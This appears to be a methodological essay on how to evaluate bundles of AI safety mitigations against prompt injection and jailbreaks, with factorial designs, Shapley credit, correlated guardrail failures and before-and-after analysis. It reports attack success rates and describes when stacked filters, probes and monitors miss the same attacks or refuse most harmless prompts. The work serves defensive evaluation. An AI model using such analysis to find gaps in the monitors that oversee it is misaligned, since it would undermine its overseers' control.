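Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran a full factorial test of two components on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection against agents doing tasks such as banking and travel booking. The Minimizer strips unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to its tools. The Sanitizer removes suspicious instructions from what the tools send back. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-4o:

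| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| Minimizer only | 18.2% | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| Sanitizer only | 0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |
| Both | 0% | 58.4% | 58.6% |

In an add-one test, the Minimizer would lower the attack success rate by 39.5 percentage points, but in a remove-one test it would make no difference, because the Sanitizer alone stops every attack. Adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer also lowers the share of tasks completed when there is no attack by 15.7 points. These results support running the Sanitizer alone.

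That conclusion depends on how strong the attacks are. Once the Sanitizer reduces the attack success rate to 0%, the benchmark has no successful attacks left for the Minimizer to stop. Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves consider the attacks in existing benchmarks weak and propose stronger ones. If some of those got past the Sanitizer, the Minimizer might prove useful.

The fourth configuration must contain only the two components. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran automated attacks on simple stand-ins for AI products and counted the vulnerabilities found. There were 40 with no defences, 25 with a refusal filter, 6 with limits on usage, and none with the full stack. Besides the filter and the limits, the full stack required authentication to see the list of tools and removed passwords from the text. The last six vulnerabilities all concerned access to tools, so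 the authentication probably removed them. But the four counts alone can't rule out a joint effect of the filter and the limits. Testing a target with only those two defences would have settled it.

### Testing a fraction of the configurations

Behavioural medicine has a well-developed approach to testing multicomponent treatments, the *multiphase optimization strategy* (MOST), which Collins and colleagues created. *Integrating implementation science and intervention optimization* describes its three phases. In the preparation phase, researchers choose candidate components. In the optimization phase, they test the candidates experimentally and decide which to keep, considering cost as well as performance. In the evaluation phase, they test the resulting package, typically against a control. A developer that tests only a finished bundle skips the optimization phase.

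The experiment in that phase is often a factorial, because a factorial uses each participant's data to estimate several effects. In a 2 × 2 test of a filter and safety training with 1,000 attacks per configuration, all 4,000 attacks are used to estimate each mitigation's average effect, by comparing the 2,000 attacks made with it in place to the 2,000 made without it. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* calculates that 512 participants are enough to test five components in one factorial experiment, whereas five separate experiments would need 2,560.

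Factorial tests have also helped to trim hospital care bundles. *Don't just do it* (Linam, Trivedi and Schaffzin, 2022) describes one such test, in children's intensive care units, of ways to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters. Adding a chlorhexidine scrub and chlorhexidine-impregnated sponges was not associated with fewer infections.

A *fractional factorial* runs a carefully chosen subset of the configurations. The price is *aliasing*, which means that the design gives one number for two or more different effects and cannot separate them. Take a half-fraction of three components, with invented results:

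| Configuration | Filter | Training | Monitor | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | On | Off | Off | 40% |
| Training only | Off | On | Off | 40% |
| Monitor only | Off | Off | On | 40% |
| All three | On | On | On | 20% |

The usual estimate of the filter's effect is the average rate with the filter on, minus the average with it off. Here that is (40 + 20)/2 − (40 + 40)/2 = −10 points. The same calculation gives −10 points each for the training and the monitor, so all three components look equally useful.

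Now suppose that the filter actually does nothing, and that training and the monitor cut attack success from 40% to 20% only when both are on. This produces exactly the results in the table. The half-fraction misses it because what it estimates is

the filter's average effect + ½ × the interaction between training and the monitor.

The filter's average effect is 0 and the interaction is −20 points, which gives an estimate of −10 points. The other half of the factorial consists of the configuration with no components and the three pairs. In that half, the interaction term has the opposite sign, so the filter appears to raise attack success by 10 points. Averaging the two halves gives the correct effect of 0, but requires testing all eight configurations.

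Aliasing is less of a problem with more components. With five, a half-fraction can be chosen so that each component's average effect is aliased only with a four-way interaction, and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. Researchers are often willing to assume that these higher-order interactions are small. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers* uses 16 of the 32 possible combinations, chosen so that the average effects and two-way interactions can still be estimated. No participant in that study receives usual care alone, so an evaluator who copied the design for a safety bundle would have to add a configuration with every mitigation off to compare the full bundle with none directly.

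*Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) treats the choice between complete and reduced factorials as a balance between scientific aims and the resources required. For three safeguards, the half-fraction is usually not worth using, because it saves only four configurations and large two-way interactions are common among safeguards, as the tests by Chen and colleagues showed.

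### Dividing the credit in Anthropic's November 2025 table

An evaluator who has measured every configuration may still have to work out how much each component contributed. In November 2025, Anthropic published attack success rates for its Chrome extension, covering each of four models with no safeguards, the old safeguards and the improved ones. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment.

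| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4 with the old safeguards to Opus 4.5 with the improved ones would reduce attack success from 10.7% to 1.4%, a drop of 9.3 percentage points. How much of that drop is due to the new model depends on which change is made first.

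| Order of the changes | Credit to the model | Credit to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 10.7 − 7.6 = 3.1 points | 7.6 − 1.4 = 6.2 points |
| Safeguards first | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 points | 10.7 − 2.0 = 8.7 points |
| Average of the two orders | 1.85 points | 7.45 points |

Switching to Opus 4.5 accounts for 33% of the drop if it comes before the improved safeguards and 6% if it comes after. Both calculations are correct. The improved safeguards stop most of the attacks that Opus 4.5 would have resisted on its own, so the switch has less effect after them.

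The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of dividing gains among cooperating players. As *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) explains, a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds across every order in which the players could join. The values always sum to the total effect, here 9.3 points. Five components can be added in 120 orders, and calculating the values exactly requires the outcomes of all 32 configurations.

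Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide credit among mitigations when there is no reason to prefer one order of adding them over another, but they are a poor guide to what to change. An operator running Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards would lose 6.2 points of protection by going back to the old safeguards, but only 0.6 points by going back to Sonnet 4 instead. These figures can be read directly from the table and are not Shapley values.

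The order of the two changes hardly matters when their effects are measured as ratios. Switching from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 multiplies the attack success rate by 7.6/10.7 ≈ 0.71 with the old safeguards and by 1.4/2.0 = 0.70 with the improved ones. A report could say that the new model reduces successful attacks by about 30% under either set of safeguards. The reduction is larger with no safeguards, where Opus 4.5's rate is 0.58 times Sonnet 4's. The old safeguards narrowed this relative gap because they cut Sonnet 4's rate by 22% but Opus 4.5's by only 5%.

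These numbers support only limited conclusions. Each rate is a share of the attacks that model encountered, so the rates may describe different attacks. The attacker also adapts, so each configuration faces attacks chosen to beat it. That is realistic, but part of any difference between configurations may come from how well the attacker happened to do. With 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per configuration, the 0.6-point difference between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 under the improved safeguards has a margin of error of roughly 0.7 points. The true margin is probably wider, because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together.

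The safeguards are also a bundle. Between the old and improved versions, Anthropic changed both the classifiers that detect attacks and the intervention that guides the model after a detection. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the 7.45 points. Likewise, "the model" combines every difference in training between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5.

The reduction credited to the safeguards may also depend on which attacks are used. In November 2025, the improved safeguards cut Opus 4.5's attack success rate by more than 80%, from 8.0% to 1.4%. On the harder test that Anthropic reported in August 2026, the strongest safeguards from November 2025 cut the rate by only about 5%, although the grader and the model's reasoning settings had also changed. Even with those other changes, the difference is a reason not to treat 7.45 points as a fixed property of those safeguards.

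### LlamaFirewall's two guardrails

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source guardrails for AI agents that Meta uses in its own products. One of them, PromptGuard 2, is a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks in incoming text. Another, AlignmentCheck, uses a language model to check the agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has diverted it. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026) reports results on AgentDojo for each alone and for the two together.

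| Configuration | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 only | 7.5% | Not given |
| AlignmentCheck only | 2.9% | Not given |
| Combined | 1.75% | 42.7% |

According to that account, the combined configuration also ran a third guardrail, CodeShield, which checks the code the agent writes for security flaws. CodeShield probably did little against AgentDojo's attacks, but the fourth configuration still contains an extra component, as Maiorano's does.

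PromptGuard 2 prevents 10.1 successful attacks per 100 attempts when it works alone, but only 1.15 when added to AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck prevents 14.7 alone and 5.75 when added to PromptGuard 2. Averaging each guardrail's two figures gives its Shapley value, which is about 5.6 points for PromptGuard 2 and 10.2 for AlignmentCheck. Attacks succeed 17.6% of the time with neither guardrail, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. If each guardrail removed the same fraction of attacks whether or not the other was running, the rate with both would be 7.5 × 2.9 ÷ 17.6 ≈ 1.2%. The actual rate is 1.75%, which suggests that they tend to miss some of the same attacks.

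Even the single-guardrail results depend on the version tested. *Cybersecurity for Agents* gives 3.3% for PromptGuard 2 on AgentDojo in a comparison with rival classifiers. A different threshold could explain the gap between 3.3% and 7.5%. If the combined system used the version that scored 3.3%, PromptGuard 2's Shapley value would rise to 7.7 points and AlignmentCheck's would fall to 8.1, making them nearly equal.

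The combination also lowers the share of tasks completed by 5 points, about a tenth of the unprotected agent's rate. Without the completion rates for each guardrail alone, nobody can tell which one causes the loss. AlignmentCheck alone already cuts the attack success rate to 2.9%, so if PromptGuard 2 causes most of the loss, a developer might reasonably drop it and accept an attack success rate 1.15 points higher.

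Attack success rates can completely hide this kind of drawback. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) looked at 110 attacks that succeeded against an undefended agent but failed against the defended one. In 76 of them, the defended agent only wrote plans and never used a tool, but the benchmark counted each case as a blocked attack.

### Why interactions need more data

In a 2 × 2 test with n attacks on each configuration and attack success rates near p, each measured rate has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n. A component's average effect is half the sum of two differences, so its variance is also about p(1 − p)/n. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, without halving, so its variance is about 4p(1 − p)/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is therefore twice as large, and measuring it as precisely as the average effect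 takes four times as many attacks.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs a standard error no larger than the effect divided by 2.8. With an invented attack success rate of about 20%, that gives these approximate sizes:

| Effect to detect | Attacks per configuration | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 5 points | 500 | 2,000 |
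| Interaction of 5 points | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 8,000 | 32,000 |

An interaction half as large as a component's average effect thus takes 16 times as much data to detect. Some textbooks define the interaction as half the quantity used here, but this also halves its standard error, so the number of attacks needed stays the same.

Running the same attacks on every configuration reduces the number needed to detect a difference. Suppose a filter lowers attack success from 20% to 15%, and every attack that fails without the filter also fails with it. Comparing the configurations attack by attack then takes about a sixth as many attacks per configuration as drawing a new random set for each.

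Randomness in the agent reduces the advantage of comparing attack by attack. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* found that changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, changed about 10% of one agent's results. If 10% of results in the filter example also flipped at random, half in each direction, comparing attack by attack would only halve the number needed. The paper also used the largest difference between seeds to set a margin for randomness, and the defence's effect was too large for the agent's randomness to explain in only four of the 18 combinations of agent and defence tested.

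A paper can easily report an interaction that its data don't adequately support, as a factorial test in *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows. Teams of AI agents operated a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. An attack succeeded if the plant lost a critical safety function. The study varied whether the plant began in normal operation or in an accident, whether an AI safety advisor was present, and whether a stack of ten guardrails was on. It included about 72 sessions in each of the eight configurations for each of two models. The table gives attack success without and then with the guardrails.

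| Start | Advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Normal | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Accident | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| Accident | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Average change | | −6.9 points | +2.1 points |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the same guardrails can help one model and hurt another. The averages alone don't establish this, because they differ by 9 points and the margin of error on that difference, with this many sessions, is about 10. The evidence is stronger for normal operation with the advisor present, where the guardrails' effects on the two models differ by 26.5 points, with a margin of about 18. But this is the most extreme of four comparisons, and the attacker wrote new messages for each model. Lee and colleagues say the largest differences need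 to be confirmed with repeated seeds.

*When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports that filters based on LlamaGuard lowered attack success against GPT-4o but raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the effect of a mitigation can reverse between models like this, a developer planning to use one bundle with several models should include the model as a factor in the test.

### Spending a limited budget

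A decision about the whole bundle, or about dropping one particular component, needs only two configurations, and every run should go into those two.

If the decision is still open, a developer with five components could start with eight configurations: no components, all five, the bundle without each component in turn, and the bundle without the two components most likely to do the same job. The last configuration would show whether those two are redundant, which removing one component at a time can't detect. This plan compares the full bundle with none and shows what the developer would lose by dropping any single component, but it doesn't measure every interaction.

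A developer can also reduce the number of factors by counting components that will always run together, such as a monitor and the suspension rule that depends on it, as one. Lee and colleagues did this with all ten of their guardrails, since testing every combination would have required 1,024 configurations before varying anything else. This approach measures the combined effect of the grouped components but not their individual effects.

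A developer can evaluate some configurations without new runs. If several filters read the same request and none alters it, the developer can record every filter's score once and later calculate what any combination would have blocked. Karne's seven monitors all scored the same requests, so comparing pairs of them took only arithmetic. This method fails when a component changes the text or the model's behaviour, or when attackers respond to a refusal by trying something else.

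Whatever design the developer uses, they need to retest the chosen configuration on new attacks, because picking the best of many results favours configurations that scored well by chance. Suppose that all 32 configurations of five components have a true attack success rate of 10%, and each is tested on its own random set of 500 attacks. The lowest measured rate will typically be around 7%, although that configuration is no safer than the others. The evaluation phase of MOST provides this retest by testing the selected package again as a whole.

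## Testing the assembled system instead of adding up its parts

A developer can measure a bundle's attack success rate by attacking the *assembled stack*, which means all the components running together in their deployed order, or calculate it from separate measurements of each component. For example, if an input filter and an output filter each let 20% of attacks through, multiplying the two rates gives 4% for the pair. This is correct only if the filters' failures are unrelated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared the two approaches for a stack of seven safeguards. Wherever the data could show a difference, the calculation overstated the stack's performance, both at stopping attacks and at answering harmless requests.

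### When two components miss the same attacks

Let p1 and p2 be the shares of attacks that get past each component, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2)).

The first term is the multiplication rule. The second is the covariance of the two failures, or how much more often they coincide than they would by chance. If p1 and p2 are both 0.2, the square root equals 0.16, so joint failure is 4% when ρ is 0, 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when ρ is 1. At ρ = 0.5, the second filter is still worth adding because it cuts attack success from 20% to 12%, although 12% is three times the rate given by the multiplication rule.

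When the two rates differ, even a moderate correlation can mean complete overlap. If one component lets through 5% of attacks and another lets through 20%, including all of that 5%, the weaker component adds nothing to the stronger one, yet ρ is only 0.46. It therefore helps to compare a correlation with the largest value the two rates allow.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures on 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as destroying data or leaking credentials. A set of pattern-matching rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, the two together would miss 1.4%, and they missed 1.3%. Under the same assumption, two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% would together miss 1.1%, but they missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Karne similarly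 found that 15 of the 21 possible pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Yang also expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate:

number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates).

By this measure the two judges are worth about 1.3 layers, while the rules and one judge are worth about 2.

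Improving one component may not improve the whole stack. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule set's miss rate on its own fell by a fifth. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the new rule set stopped the same actions as the old one, because those judges already stopped the extra actions it caught.

An independent component can still be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of a subset of actions from areas they were not written for, mostly cloud and software infrastructure. Yang's set of actions was also fixed, so these results don't show what would happen if an attacker studied the rules and wrote an action that none of them matched.

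### Three meanings of failing together

Once an attacker can adapt, "these two safeguards fail together" becomes ambiguous. Alotaibi and Ahmed use *behaviour* for a harmful thing that an attacker wants from the model, which the attacker can ask for with many different prompts. They then define three estimands:

- *Shared vulnerability* is the extent to which an attacker can obtain the same behaviours past each component, using a new prompt for each one.
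- *Same-input failure* is how often a single prompt gets past both components. The formula above describes this quantity.
- *Assembled-stack success* is how often an attacker who works against the whole system obtains the behaviour.

Shared vulnerability, same-input failure and assembled-stack success can differ widely. Suppose, as an invented example, that for each of 100 behaviours an attacker finds one prompt that gets past filter A and another that gets past filter B, but each filter blocks all the prompts that get past the other. Shared vulnerability is 100%, because the attacker can obtain every behaviour past either filter alone. Same-input failure on these 200 prompts is 0%, because none of them gets past both. Assembled-stack success could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of the behaviours the attacker can obtain with a new prompt that gets past both filters.

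Same-input results can also mislead because the formula assumes that both components receive the same prompt, but in a deployed stack one component may change the next one's input. In tests by Chen and colleagues, for example, CommandSans deleted the marks that another defence had added.

Evaluators often attack each safeguard separately and record which behaviours get through, so they have data only for shared vulnerability. Putting those rates into the formula treats different prompts as if they were the same prompt.

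### Attacking seven safeguards together

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main experiment on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot from 2023. Their safeguards were:

- a guard model that checks both the request and the answer;
- two probes that read the chatbot's activations, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer;
- a likelihood filter that blocks improbable text;
- an anomaly filter that looks for odd strings of characters;
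- a priming prompt, which is an added instruction that makes the chatbot readier to refuse;
- an aggregator, which gives the chatbot several slightly garbled copies of the request and returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. An automated attacker that knew which safeguards it faced then tried to obtain 100 harmful behaviours. They ran this test three times, giving 300 attempts per configuration. They also sent each configuration 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones.

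| Configuration | Attack success, of 300 attempts | False refusals, of 100 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 26% |
| All except the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

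The guard model alone lowers attack success from 74% to 3%. Adding the other six safeguards lowers it to 2%, a difference that could easily be chance, and raises false refusals from 26% to 83%. An evaluator who compared only the full stack with no safeguards would report a drop from 74% to 2% and credit it to all seven safeguards.

Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the stack's result from its parts by counting the behaviours that the attacker had obtained against every component when each was tested alone. For all seven safeguards, the predicted rate is 2%, the same as the measured rate. This match means little, because the guard model alone lets through so few attacks that neither figure could be much higher.

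Without the guard model, the predicted attack success rate is 47% and the measured rate is 57%, a gap too large to be chance. The best single component in this smaller stack is the aggregator, with an attack success rate of 65%. Adding the other five components should have lowered that rate by 17 percentage points, but lowered it by only 7. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member.

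They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the components, but much of it may be due to luck in the attacks. An attacker may obtain a behaviour in one run but not in the next. In two runs against the undefended chatbot, each with a success rate of 74%, the successes had an average correlation of 0.62. By the formula, both runs succeed on about 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 67% of behaviours. The same method would predict 67% for two safeguards that do nothing, although attacks on that pair would still succeed 74% of the time. For three of the four pairs they tested, the prediction was between 65% and 67%.

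In an earlier version of the study, the prediction was too high instead of too low. The predicted attack success rate against the six safeguards was 19%, but the attacker obtained none of the 100 behaviours because it never found a prompt that got past all six. Alotaibi and Ahmed later changed how they set the thresholds and randomised the searches, so the two versions tested different systems. Still, the opposite errors are a good reason not to correct a prediction by simply adding a safety margin.

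### Harmless requests that only the combination refuses

The gap is larger for harmless requests. The stack refuses 83 of the 100 harmless prompts, 23 more than the components' separate results would predict. The 83 consist of 60 that at least one component refuses when run alone and 23 that none of them does. The result was the same in all three repetitions.

The prediction would be exact if every component only admitted or blocked requests, because such filters don't affect one another's decisions. But the priming prompt and the aggregator change what the chatbot reads instead of blocking requests, so its response can depend on both changes at once.

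Suppose a student asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop. With the priming prompt alone, the chatbot is more cautious but still answers because the question is clear. With the aggregator alone, the question arrives with scrambled letters, and the chatbot guesses what the student means. With both, the more cautious chatbot refuses because "kill" appears in a garbled sentence, a result that testing each component alone would not reveal.

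The results for the stack without the guard model support this explanation. It refuses 82 harmless prompts, although its six components refuse only 56 between them when run separately, so the guard model isn't needed to produce the extra refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed report results on harmless prompts only for single components and the two large stacks, but a factorial test of the priming prompt and the aggregator would show whether these two are enough to produce the extra refusals.

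The components tend to refuse the same harmless prompts, so only 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one component, compared with the 81% expected if refusals were independent. The assembled stack refused 83%, so a developer who adds up the parts might underestimate how many harmless prompts a deep stack will refuse. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that sound risky, 90% were refused by at least one component, and the stack refused all but two.

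Combined mitigations sometimes add no more overhead than the sum of what each adds alone. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences that protect an AI agent's stored memories from tampering, using only harmless conversations. Two used a language model and added 1.5% and 3.0% to the number of tokens processed. All four together added 4.5%, exactly the sum, with no detectable loss of accuracy. The defences had little chance to interact, because two never acted, one blocked 0.4% of conversation turns and one dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked.

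Even so, assembling the defences before testing them caused a failure that separate tests would not have found. When Bhowmik wrapped them around one another, the one that checks retrieved memories could no longer reach the memory store and failed on every question. The error was obvious because the program crashed, and Bhowmik fixed it before the reported runs. If the component had silently let everything through instead, the stack might have appeared to work with no added drawbacks. Testers should therefore confirm that every component returned a decision on every item it was supposed to screen.

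Luo and Han tested three combinations of safeguards on two newer chatbots, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without safeguards, neither model refused any of 250 harmless questions. With two input filters together, both models refused 1.2% of them. The combinations that also checked outputs refused between 7.2% and 8.0%. All three combinations cut attack success by between 85% and 100%.

Because Luo and Han give only the combined rates for these questions, readers can't tell whether any of the refusals came from the combination alone. They chose the safeguards one stage at a time, and they acknowledge that this method finds the best overall combination only if the stages don't interact. They also chose attacks that worked against undefended models, so an attacker who adapted to the safeguards might do better.

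### Checking that the safeguards caused the result

Two components' failures can be correlated for reasons unrelated to either component. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment includes three controls that other evaluators could copy.

One check is to repeat the attack with no safeguards running. The behaviours that succeeded in two runs against the undefended chatbot had a correlation of about 0.62, with individual estimates from 0.56 to 0.66. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlation between the behaviours that got past each component ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. No pair exceeded the undefended average by more than 0.03, so the study doesn't show that any two safeguards share a weakness of their own. Without the undefended runs, the correlations between safeguards would look like strong evidence of shared blind spots.

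Much of the correlation arises because some behaviours are easy to obtain from this chatbot and others are hard, whichever safeguard is running. Adjusting for how often the attacker obtained each behaviour from the undefended chatbot removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs. The repeated runs were unstable. With two runs, no pair was above the undefended correlation, but a third run put five pairs slightly above it. An evaluator who can do only two runs should therefore be wary of small differences.

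Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 attack prompts and scored every safeguard, as well as the undefended chatbot, on all of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of the prompts, so both passed on the chatbot's own answers and their failures had a correlation of exactly 1. That correlation would normally suggest that the two safeguards are duplicates. An evaluator can recognise that they blocked nothing because their failures also correlated perfectly with those of the undefended chatbot.

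A high block rate can be just as uninformative. In a repeat of the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, another open model from 2023 but one that refuses more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Yet its failures still correlated at 0.97 with those of the undefended model, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, as was true of the monitors Karne tested.

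The remaining control concerns the grader, a language model that judged whether each answer was harmful. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave it the same answer twice, its verdict changed in 4.7% of cases, so they graded each answer five times and took the majority verdict. The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly in runs where the attack had worked. A second grader found 167 of the 240 harmful. Counting all the grader's refusals as failed attacks would have made most of the safeguards, and the undefended chatbot, look 7 to 9 points safer than they were.

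One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers, most of them difficult cases, and judged 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated grading. Using the researcher's labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 points, depending on the safeguard. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 74% and 3%, but they could reverse the ranking of safeguards that are only a few points apart.

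Evaluators also have to decide what counts as stopping an attack. In Yang's tests, one judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking or allowing them. The judge missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if the reviewer would have stopped all 47, and 9.8% if there was no reviewer. Adding this judge to a stack of three others catches 21 more dangerous actions with a reviewer, but only 13 without one. The human reviewer is therefore part of the assembled stack, and a test that leaves the reviewer out should not count referrals as successes.

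The stack can also change during a test. Yang requested a judge by its product name and later found that the provider had used a different version in 50 of 112 batches. The switch was more common for some kinds of action than others, which could have distorted comparisons between them. Recording the model version on every call takes almost no effort and lets the evaluator check for such changes.

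### The same stack against another attacker or on another model

The guard model's result depended heavily on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the component tests with a second automated attacker that tried about a thirtieth as many prompts per behaviour. The second attacker did worse than the first against every other safeguard, but it got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first.

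The second attacker succeeded in only 22% of its attempts on the chatbot with no safeguards, so the guard model lowered its success rate by about 3 points, which could be chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the guard model, because attacks on defended systems started from prompts that had already worked on the undefended one. Even so, the guard model cut attack success by 71 points against one attacker and had little measurable effect against another. The full stack's 2% attack success rate was measured against the first attacker. The rate could be much higher against the second, because the stack relies so heavily on the guard model.

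The likelihood filter's effectiveness also depended on the attack. It blocked every prompt in one fixed set of attacks but none from the first automated attacker. An attacker with access to both methods would choose the one that worked, so any report of a low attack success rate should describe the attacker and how many attempts they had.

The effect also depends on the chatbot. On one set of identical prompts, the aggregator lowered attack success against Vicuna from 76% to 54%. On another set, it appeared to raise attack success against Llama-2 from 42% to 53%, although that increase could be due to chance.

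The full stack on Llama-2 blocked all 300 attacks, but it also refused all 100 harmless prompts, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it recognises attacks. The undefended model already refused half of those harmless prompts. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 1.3% predicted from the components' individual results and 5.3% for the best single component.

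Both chatbots date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, and the study covers only attacks made in a single message. Its percentages are not estimates for current systems, which use different models and safeguards. Its lessons about measurement still apply, because components can interact, attacks can succeed in one run and fail in the next, and a grader can make mistakes.

Applying the same methods to a stronger system may be difficult. Correlations are undefined if a component never fails, and unreliable if it rarely does. On Llama-2, where attacks on the undefended model succeeded only about 15% of the time, the correlation between repeated undefended runs varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too unstable to compare with anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest two quick checks before testing any safeguards: running the attacks on the undefended model and sending it the harmless prompts. If almost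 no attacks succeed or almost no harmless prompts get answers, the evaluator needs a different set of attacks or prompts.

If every attack on the assembled stack fails, the evaluator can still report an upper limit on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the rate is probably below about 1%, by the usual 95% standard. If those 300 attempts are three at each of 100 behaviours, they are not fully independent, so the limit is somewhat higher. The limit applies only to that attacker, with that number of attempts, against that version of the stack.

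## Reading a before-and-after change in a live product

Testers in a laboratory can send the same attacks to a system with its safeguards on and with them off. A developer that has shipped a bundle to all its users often has only a record of how the rate of harm changed around the release date. Write E_before and E_after for averages over the conversations of each period. The change then equals

{E_after[Y(1)] − E_after[Y(0)]} + {E_after[Y(0)] − E_before[Y(0)]}.

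The first difference is the bundle's effect on the later conversations. The second is drift, the change that would have happened without the release. In the opening example, harmful conversations fell from 40 to 10 per 10,000. If the rate would have drifted down to 25 anyway, the bundle prevented 15 per 10,000, not 30. Nobody can observe that rate of 25, because every conversation in the second month ran with the bundle on.

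### What else changes around a release

Users bring different conversations from one month to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how much this matters at OpenAI. They had GPT-5.4 write the next reply in conversations from its own deployment and from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Although the model and test setup were the same, the rates of misbehaviour differed by a factor of about 2.5 in the most affected of 20 categories. In a before-and-after comparison, a shift of that size could look like a 60% fall in misbehaviour. Changes in what users bring may not explain the whole difference, because the conversations also contain earlier replies from whichever model was running at the time.

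Rates also change while a single model is in service. In the same data, the median variation during a model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may have caused some of the variation.

Attackers also adapt. If they need a few weeks to find a way round a new filter, the first month's results will make the bundle look better than it is. Or they may move to a rival chatbot, as in the opening example.

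A new grader or monitor can create or hide a change in recorded harm, as the earlier example of the monitor and the review process showed. A new definition of harm can do the same. Suppose a developer tracks 1,000 conversations with signs of psychosis, and 30% of them get a bad reply. It then widens its guidelines to also cover 1,000 milder cases, of which 6% get a bad reply. The overall rate falls by 40%, from 30% to 18%, although the model has not changed. Regrading a sample of the earlier conversations under the new definition would reveal the problem.

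### Test cases that the old system failed

Developers often build tests from their systems' past failures, which makes the results subject to *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an extreme measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed that the children of tall parents were usually a little shorter than their parents. Tests of language models are prone to it because a prompt that produces a failure once may not do so again.

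In an invented example, a developer runs 10,000 prompts through its old system once. The system fails half the time on the 1,000 hard prompts and 2% of the time on the 9,000 easy ones, so it fails on 500 + 180 = 680 prompts. The developer uses these 680 prompts as its test set, then trains a new system that fails half as often on every prompt.

| | Failures on the 680 chosen prompts | Failures on all 10,000 prompts |
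|---|---|---|
| Old system, original run | 680 (100%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| Old system, run again | 254 (37%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| New system | 127 (19%) | 340 (3.4%) |

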